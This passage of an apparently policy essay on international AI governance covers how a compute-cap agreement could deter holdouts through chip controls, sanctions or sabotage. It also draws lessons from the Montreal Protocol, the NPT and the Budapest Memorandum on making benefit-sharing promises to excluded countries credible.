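Other countries could afford the hardware for one large training run. About 13,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and they would cost around $400 million at 2025 prices. If a country needed a new data centre, building it might take from four months, the fastest so far, to Huawei's two years. With three months of training, the total would be roughly seven months to a little over two years. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer after the United States and China would need a couple of years. That is near the top of the range, which seems reasonable because a newcomer would also have to recruit people who know how to train such a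 model.

A newcomer could download an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier and begin improving it immediately. The weights do not include the training data or all the methods, so they are more useful for adapting a model than for building its successor. If an agreement stopped developers from publishing more open-weight models, newcomers would take longer to catch up.

Chips could be the hardest thing for a holdout to get. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide. For now, a country that the United States and its allies refuse to supply can't simply buy them from China. An agreement without China might therefore have six to nine months before a holdout caught up, while one that included China might have one to two years, or longer if it controlled chips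 well.

### From inducements to sabotage

Countries that want a holdout to join can make membership more valuable, make staying out more costly, or make the holdout's project less likely to succeed. Let *V* be the value of winning alone, *p* the chance of success, *s* the cost of sanctions and lost trade, and *b* the benefits of joining. Staying out pays when

*pV* − *s* > *b*.

If a holdout is certain to win a prize worth 12, sanctions and benefits together must be worth at least 12 to persuade it to join. If denying it chips cuts its chance of success to a quarter, they need only be worth 3. Chip controls therefore reduce how large the other measures must be. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring it almost unlimited power might refuse to join even if its chance of success is small.

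| Measure | Effect on the holdout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements, such as supervised computing power and technical help | Joining is worth more | Access may not satisfy a country that wants its own frontier AI |
| Denial of chips and chipmaking equipment | Success is less likely | Smuggling, renting chips abroad and home-made chips |
| Import bans on its AI services | Its companies lose customers | It can still use its AI at home, and anyone can download open weights |
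| Sanctions and visa bans | Staying out costs more | They work slowly, if at all |
| Disruption of its project | The project stops or slows | Possible war |

Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage countries to join. For those that stay out, they would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If that failed, or if someone was found to be working towards superintelligence, governments would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions. They would try other ways of disrupting the project only after that. The MIRI Technical Governance Team puts cyberattacks first among these, followed by seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, governments could destroy the hardware.

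The coalition would also put pressure on individuals. The draft's ban on certain research would apply to the parties' citizens anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. These measures are a sensible response to a company that moves to escape a limit, since its staff, chips and customers would probably still have ties to the parties.

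A state that left would still be subject to these measures. Over 12 months, it would have to help neutralise its own large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it later if it raced for superintelligence. This would prevent a party from using a short notice period to prepare a training run while it waits to leave. But a government that joined would be accepting a duty it could never fully escape, which may put off the countries whose membership matters most.

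North Korea and Iran have been cited as precedents, but neither is very reassuring. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Foreign governments repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, but the dispute still led to open fighting in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

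*Against racing to AGI* and other critiques of deterrence by sabotage warn of this kind of escalation. A treaty would not remove the danger, because it binds only the states that accept it, and a holdout would see a strike on its data centre as an ordinary act of war. The attackers would need authority from the UN Security Council or a convincing claim of self-defence, which is hard to make when the AI system does not yet exist. If the holdout had nuclear weapons, the last steps would be almost unusable. Once the United States and China are both parties, those steps are a plausible threat against a small country, but they would be a terrible way to deal with the United States or China.

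### Two coalitions built on chips

Two proposals rely mainly on access to chips, and neither includes a plan to attack outsiders. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, borrows the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power while trying to limit the spread of weapons. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the coalition, because together they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would make three commitments:

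1. **Safety regulation.** They would hold frontier AI in their own countries to common standards, aimed only at preventing global catastrophes.
2. **Benefit sharing.** The countries that gained most from AI would give others access to it, to the resources for building it, or to the income it produces.
3. **Non-proliferation.** They would work together to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members, for example by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing and by protecting model weights from theft.

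The commitments support one another because the shared benefits compensate members for accepting regulation, and the export controls stop non-members from undercutting them. Governments would write the standards into their own laws, and the coalition would check compliance through inspections and reviews by other members. The coalition could expel members that failed to comply and cut them off from frontier hardware and software.

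Expulsion is a weak threat if a member can keep what it has received. O'Keefe warns that a country could take shared chips or model weights and then leave. The coalition could avoid this by running the models on its own servers and giving members access that it can cut off, but many countries would dislike depending on such access. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join.

Belfield proposes the other design, a Secure Chips Agreement, and compares it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Its central rule is that a country may import the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency has certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments would start with a chip registry and random audits, and later add security features to the chips. The agency would also promote research and wider access to AI.

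| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What members get | Chips, plus a choice of benefits such as cheaper AI, local training or cash | The right to import advanced chips, and help from the agency with access to AI |
| What they give up | Freedom to regulate frontier AI loosely; the richest also pay for the benefits | Freedom to regulate frontier AI loosely, and some privacy about their chips |
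| What non-members lose | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models | Imports of advanced chips |

Belfield's rule is simpler and probably fairer, because any country could in principle earn a certificate, whatever its alliances. O'Keefe's proposal offers more to countries that would have little use for a shipment of advanced chips. Both proposals depend on frontier AI continuing to need many chips from a few suppliers. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train models across many scattered sites.

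Neither design gives its members much leverage over China, which has its own chip industry and could one day sell chips to countries the coalition has turned away. Huawei's supply shortage prevents such sales for now. If the coalition wants access to chips to remain a strong inducement, it therefore needs China to join as a supplier and to accept limits on its own AI development.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

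The Montreal Protocol has been the most successful treaty at bringing in outsiders. In September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty faced the same problem as an AI agreement, because if most countries stopped making CFCs, a country that stayed out could make them cheaply and sell them to everyone else.

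The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. They also had to stop importing from them products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the protocol would therefore lose most of its export market for these goods, and the market would shrink further each time another country joined. Non-parties that could show they were meeting the protocol's limits were exempt.

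Poorer countries got more time and then money. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still did not join, because they would have to pay for substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs and created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

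By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. The parties have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls.

An AI agreement could copy much of this. Chips are physical goods that pass through customs, and fewer companies make the best ones than ever made CFCs. The protocol also took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no state had to act first and alone. An AI agreement would need a different threshold, because the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and would meet a two-thirds rule by itself. The agreement would have to require China's ratification by name or set the figure above 80 percent.

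An AI agreement would lack several of the Montreal Protocol's other advantages. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs and profit from them, whereas nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable AI. Holdouts from the protocol mostly wanted export sales, which a trade ban could block. But a country that built a superintelligence could use it at home for research or war, which an import ban would not prevent.

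Cheating on CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Finally, it took 22 years for every country to join the protocol, which would be far too slow for AI if a single holdout could cause a disaster on its own.

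### Can export controls hold China back and bring it in?

The United States already denies China its best chips, though its policy has changed direction twice in 2026. In January it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In November its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls by renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule would align remote access with the existing limits on physical shipments.

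The November rule also affects countries that are not rivals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China. American companies operating there are exempt. The rule took effect three days after it was filed. If Indonesia or Brazil is offered chips in return for joining an agreement, its government will remember how quickly the United States changed the terms.

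Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, sets out the argument over chip export controls. Anthropic and many security hawks want tight controls because they think AI that builds its own successors could give the leader a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, and others reply that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner rather than keep it dependent on American chips.

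Rhodium Group estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang's side is right that strict controls would make China's chip production grow quickly, the United States would end up with five times as much computing power as China. That is the same advantage it would have if it loosened the controls and China's production grew slowly. So even on the assumption that favours Huang most, the controls would not shrink the American advantage by 2030, although American companies would still lose sales.

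That assumption is probably too strong. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips, and Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep seeking self-reliance even if US policy is muddled. The controls have surely made that effort more urgent, though. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes Chinese companies adapting to the chip shortage, for example by running models more efficiently. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

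For an international agreement, the size of the gap matters less than who knows where the chips are. When China buys foreign chips, the sellers have records that inspectors could use. Inspectors can count the chips China makes or smuggles only with Beijing's help. Export controls therefore make a limit easier to enforce at first but may make it harder to enforce later.

Tighter controls also make an offer of agreement less believable, since a joint slowdown proposed alongside them looks aimed at China alone. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China has some means of retaliating, since the American commerce secretary has said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of crucial materials. The Cairo Review's *A Costly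 Illusion of Control* argues that the rivalry between the two countries has already impeded an international framework for safe AI.

Washington could include its export controls in the bargain, offering China more chips in return for limits that inspectors can check. So far it has kept those controls out of its AI talks with Beijing. The risk of such a trade is that China could keep the chips if the deal collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

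Delivering the chips in yearly batches, to data centres open to inspectors, would limit that loss. If each batch depended on the previous year's inspections, China could lose the next batch by cheating, and the United States would never risk much more than a year's supply beyond the chips it had already seen China use lawfully. Beijing might still refuse, because it is trying to do without American chips, but the offer would at least give China something to gain, which the present controls do not.

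## How to reassure countries that have no say over frontier AI

The United States and China can each withhold something the other needs, such as chips or raw materials. Most excluded countries lack comparable leverage over either. If these countries accept a limit on AI, they will mostly be relying on promises from two governments they cannot punish, and those promises may become less reliable as AI becomes more capable.

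In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what they call a power shift. A government that breaks its word today loses trade, allies and votes at the UN. If it had far stronger AI, it might gain more from breaking its word and care less about those losses. In an invented example, a leading power would gain 2 points from bullying a smaller country but lose 5 in cooperation, so it keeps its promise not to. After a large jump in its AI, it would gain 6 and lose only 1, so it no longer has that reason to keep the promise.

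Patell and Guest also describe a type shift, a change in what the leading power wants. An election can bring in a president who never liked the promise, or a sitting president may become more aggressive once domination looks possible. No official has ever held that much power, so past restraint is limited evidence of how anyone would behave with it.

Their paper is about adversaries that Washington has a selfish reason to reassure, because they might start a war to prevent American dominance. Kenya poses no such threat, so Washington has less reason to reassure it, but doing so should be much easier than reassuring China. An excluded country also does not need to be certain that a promise will last, because without it, the country would usually face the same two powers with the same AI.

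### What the leading powers could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, classifies benefit sharing by what is shared: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It is right to include non-proliferation, because a benefit that cannot be taken back may also be impossible to control.

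An agreement could also offer security assurances, votes and published inspection results. The table gives rough judgements of how secure each would be.

| What the country gets | Who can take it away | How quickly | What that costs them | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model over the internet | The company or its government | Minutes | Lost customers | Fairly low, since the company can monitor use |
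| A copy of a model to run locally | Nobody, though updates can stop | The copy ages over months | Little | High |
| Cloud computing | The provider or its government | Minutes | Lost fees | Moderate |
| Chips on its own soil | Nobody without force, though spare parts can stop | The chips age over years | Lost sales | High |
| Income from aid budgets | The donor's government | Weeks to a year | Very little | Low |
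| Income from shares in AI companies | The government with power over the shares | Days, by freezing them | Alarm among other foreign investors | Low |
| A security assurance | The leader who gave it, or a successor | Immediately | Reputation | None |
| A seat or vote | The parties, by amending the agreement or leaving | Months | Other members may leave | Low |
| Published inspection results | The inspected governments | Before the next report | Suspicion of cheating | Low |

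Model access is the easiest benefit to deliver, since companies already sell it almost everywhere. Belfield describes two ways to provide it. People could use a model over the internet, or its developer could transfer a copy to a licensed organisation in each participating country, which would run it for local users. A developer can very easily cut off a country's online access to its models, and in January 2025 OpenAI already did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus or Venezuela. A transferred copy would keep working after a dispute, but anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its safety training. Developers could reduce that risk by transferring models a generation or two behind their best.

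Access also has to be affordable. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in early 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least 20 percent of the average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, so even free access would have done little for them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to its members, partly as a reward for accepting common rules. Such a body could stop one government from cutting off a country's access over an unrelated dispute. But if it bought its models from American companies, the US government could still cut off the whole body.

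Computing power is more flexible, because a country can use it to train its own models or to run someone else's. Countries could pool it, much as governments pool money for particle physics at CERN, or donors could pay for cloud computing. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that providers can adjust or withdraw cloud access, but a dependent country fears that. Chips on its own soil would be safer for the country but might be worse for everyone else, since *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that international coordination could become harder once many states have large amounts of computing power. A country also needs people who can use the chips. As of 2022, reportedly only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India had stayed there.

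Companies can promise money, which is useful to every country, before they have earned it. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit now to giving away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and would have sent any excess to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before returns had reached it, though the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the company.

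Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. But in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Dennis and colleagues also describe a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. This is probably the most secure way to share income, because the fund would own the shares, which would rise in value as the companies did.

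A seat on a council lets a country hear what the leading countries plan and object to it. A vote gives it much more influence if it can block something they want, such as raising the limit on AI. The rules for changing the agreement matter as much as the vote. The MIRI draft's rules would let the United States and China take away any voting rights that smaller parties received, while the rules in the If Anyone Builds It draft would not.

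Published inspection results would show an excluded country whether the leaders were keeping to the limit, but possibly too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements that rely only on verification become unstable if a brief violation could win a decisive advantage. It suggests that agreements using chips with the rules built in could be more stable in that case, once such chips exist.

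Most of these offers share benefits rather than power. Cheap models or a yearly payment can make a country richer without making it better able to refuse a demand. A country has power if it has something it could still use after the leaders in AI turned against it, such as a veto, a large data centre or a good model on its own computers. The distinction is not sharp, because enough money can buy power too.

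Leaders have a real safety reason to keep control of models and chips. Giving other countries money and votes carries much less risk of spreading dangerous AI, so these are the safest things to grant irrevocably.

Benefits that a country can lose may do harm. For example, a health service that has reorganised itself around a foreign model could be worse off after losing it than if it had never used the model. Benefit sharing has a mixed record in other fields. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that poorer countries have usually not received the benefits of research on their genetic resources, such as products for fighting pandemics.

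### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known case of countries giving up a powerful technology in return for promises. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, countries with nuclear technology would help others use it peacefully, and the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm.

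The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has inspectors who count nuclear material, seal it and monitor it with cameras. Other staff help members use nuclear technology for purposes such as radiotherapy for cancer, which gives countries with no interest in a bomb a reason to support the agency. At first, inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. The IAEA approved stronger rules in 1997, but each country chooses whether to accept them.

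The nuclear suppliers have kept their promise to share peaceful technology fairly well. South Korea, which gave up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, now runs a large fleet of reactors and has built four more in the United Arab Emirates. But the treaty did not specify how much help any country would get. In 2008 the main supplier countries also agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India got much of the same reward as countries that had complied with the treaty, without giving up its weapons.

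Progress on disarmament has been more disappointing. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals as the Cold War ended. But none of the five has disarmed, China's arsenal is growing, and the treaty set no deadline.

Non-nuclear states once had some leverage under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because its parties had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, as part of a package that included a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus at a review conference over a proposal to hold talks on creating such a zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The non-nuclear states could no longer respond by threatening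 to let the treaty lapse.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted the conference to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, sees broader divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

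The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites matter for AI because a country that opens its data centres to inspectors will want a promise that nobody will bomb those centres. Iran is a complicated example because the IAEA's board had found that the country was breaking its inspection agreement.

Many non-nuclear states also wanted promises about their own safety. A nuclear power gives a negative assurance when it promises not to use nuclear weapons against such states, and a positive assurance when it promises to seek help for them if someone else does. All five recognised nuclear powers have given negative assurances, four of them with exceptions. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so they have kept those promises so far, but they also had strong reasons of their own for restraint.

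### What Ukraine got for its warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept the means to launch them. Ukraine's parliament was reluctant to give them up. In November 1994 it passed a law to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the law would take effect only after the nuclear powers gave Ukraine security guarantees in an international legal document, as OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* recounts.

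In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (5 December 1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and would not use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked in alliance with a nuclear power, and to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if an aggressor used nuclear weapons against Ukraine or threatened to.

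Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine almost no remedy, because it required the four countries only to "consult" if a question arose about their promises. In March 2014 American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, refused to join them. The duty to go to the Security Council covered only nuclear threats and attacks, and Russia has a veto there anyway. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which the text contradicts.

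The wording also risked disappointing Ukraine. American negotiators preferred "assurances" in English because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. But the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for guarantees, and all three versions are equally valid. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) calls giving up the weapons a decision that "still haunts Kyiv".

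Another part of the bargain, the exchange of warheads for reactor fuel, went much better. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply Ukraine's nuclear power stations with fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads to Russia. The fuel arrived, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Either side could have stopped if the other had. By contrast, the promise about borders had to hold long after Ukraine had given up its leverage. Ukraine might not have been able to get a better deal, since it could not launch the missiles and would have struggled to maintain the warheads.

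| Promise | What the text specified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with peaceful nuclear technology | No amount or date | Mostly kept, but unevenly |
| Disarmament | Negotiations in good faith, with no deadline | Far fewer warheads, but none of the five has disarmed |
| No nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states | Exceptions, but no penalty | Kept so far |
| Reactor fuel for Ukraine | Amounts and a ten-month deadline for the first exchange | Kept |
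| Respect for Ukraine's borders | Consultation | Russia broke it |

### Making a promise harder to withdraw

The reactor fuel example suggests that a country should get part of its reward before it gives anything up, or as it does so. Patell and Guest doubt that an up-front payment can prove good intentions. A well-meaning government might gain 5 from calming other countries' fears. A government that planned to dominate them later would gain the same 5 now and perhaps 20 more afterwards, so it would be willing to pay at least as much. This is a serious problem for a rival trying to judge Washington's intentions, but it matters less to an excluded country, which keeps the money or the trained engineers whatever the giver's motives.

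A third party could also hold something valuable and return it only if the leading power kept its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A deposit of 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices. That might be enough to deter minor coercion, but the loss would matter very little to a country on the verge of world dominance. Such a country might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to act against both the host and the country it was coercing at the same time.

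Where the assets are held matters a great deal. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, most of them in Europe. They had good reason to, but the freeze showed that a government can lose access to its own money within days. An excluded country that owned shares in American AI companies through a New York bank would run the same risk. A fund in a third country would be somewhat safer, though the US government could still order the companies not to pay it.

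Domestic law can help a promise survive a change of government. If a law sends a fixed share of AI tax revenue abroad each year, a new president has to persuade Congress to repeal it, whereas money from the yearly budget needs fresh approval. Neither kind of funding is completely safe. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 80 percent of the programmes run by USAID, the American foreign aid agency, within two months of taking office, although Congress had funded them. In China, legislation constrains the Communist Party's leaders even less.

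Patell and Guest would also give Congress more say over the use of force, so that a president could not exploit powerful AI alone. Such a law would need careful wording. One earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered an AI-run cyberattack, which could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers.

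A stronger method would be to make the harmful act impossible. Developers could train AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to confirm that there were no secret models without the restriction. Even a research model that looks harmless might help invent a weapon. For now, an excluded country should give such guarantees very little weight.

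Mutual dependence can protect a country without relying on a court or a trustee. The Netherlands is the only source of the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the United States has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Few countries have comparable leverage, though several could become more useful to the leading AI countries by hosting data centres or negotiating together as one large market. This protection may fade when they need it most, since much stronger AI could help the leading countries make at home what they now buy abroad.

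Finally, a promise is harder to quietly ignore if it has a deadline. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have parties "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing AI's benefits, but its article on this sets no amount or deadline, so a government could give nothing for years without clearly breaking it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data with developing countries, and points to the technology-transfer provisions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Those provisions require rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest countries, but they also don't specify how much, and poor countries have long complained about the results.

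Fixed quarterly payments would let a country notice a breach while it still had something to withhold. The fund under the Montreal Protocol similarly had a set sum for each three-year period.

### A mid-sized country considers an offer

Imagine a country of 50 million people with good universities and no frontier developer. The United States and China have agreed on a compute cap and ask this country to accept the same limit. In return, they offer free access to their models, a pledge not to use AI to coerce it, and a share of 1 percent of their AI companies' revenue, which would be divided among all countries without frontier AI in proportion to population.

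The country would give up little that it could use soon, because it cannot afford a frontier training run. But it would also gain little from the revenue share. If the American and Chinese companies together took in $500 billion a year, one percent would be $5 billion, and the country's portion would be about $39 million. Free access for five million of its workers would be worth about 30 times as much, since subscriptions at $20 a month would cost $1.2 billion a year.

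Suppose the two powers plan to provide the models over the internet, pay from their yearly budgets and announce the pledge at a summit. A new American president could end the American part of all three within weeks. The country should ask for stronger terms:

- **Model access.** A licensed local organisation would run a copy of a recent model, under international inspection.
- **Revenue share.** A fund in a third country would own shares in the AI companies and pay out the dividends every three months.
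- **No-coercion pledge.** A written agreement would name the acts it forbids, such as threatening to cut off the models that run public services.

Even with these terms, the three would not last equally well.

| Promise | Rank after a change of government | Rank after a large jump in the leaders' AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | 1 | 2 |
| Revenue share | 2 | 1 |
| No-coercion pledge | 3 | 3 |

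The local copy would best survive a change of government, because a new president could stop its updates but not switch it off. After a large jump in AI, however, the country would be left with an old model while the leaders used a far better one. They might refuse to share it, perhaps for good safety reasons.

The revenue share is more exposed to a hostile president, who could block the dividends. It would be more likely to survive a jump in AI, since the fund's income should rise with the companies' success. If the country's portion grew in line with a tenfold rise in revenue, it would get about $390 million a year. But the leaders would then gain ten times as much by stopping the payments, and would have less need for anyone's goodwill. This promise would probably last longest, but the country could not count on it. The country would at least keep what it had already received.

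The no-coercion pledge is the commitment least likely to survive a change of president or a jump in AI capabilities. A new president could ignore it on the first day. After a jump in capabilities, a country without frontier AI would need the pledge most, just when the US and China had the least to lose by breaking it. The country could threaten to stop respecting the cap, but that would not worry the US or China much, because it could not afford to exceed the cap anyway.

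A country with no say over frontier AI would do better to negotiate alongside others in the same position. They could agree that if either of the two leading powers missed a payment or coerced one of them, they would all stop buying AI from that power's companies and bar those companies from their data centres. The leading powers would still care about this for as long as they needed foreign customers and computing power.

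The cap may be worth more to this country than anything it gets in return. All three promises become less reliable if the leaders' AI advances rapidly, and a cap that held would delay that. The country should therefore care a great deal about who can raise the cap, and would be sensible to accept a smaller revenue share in exchange for a vote on raising it.
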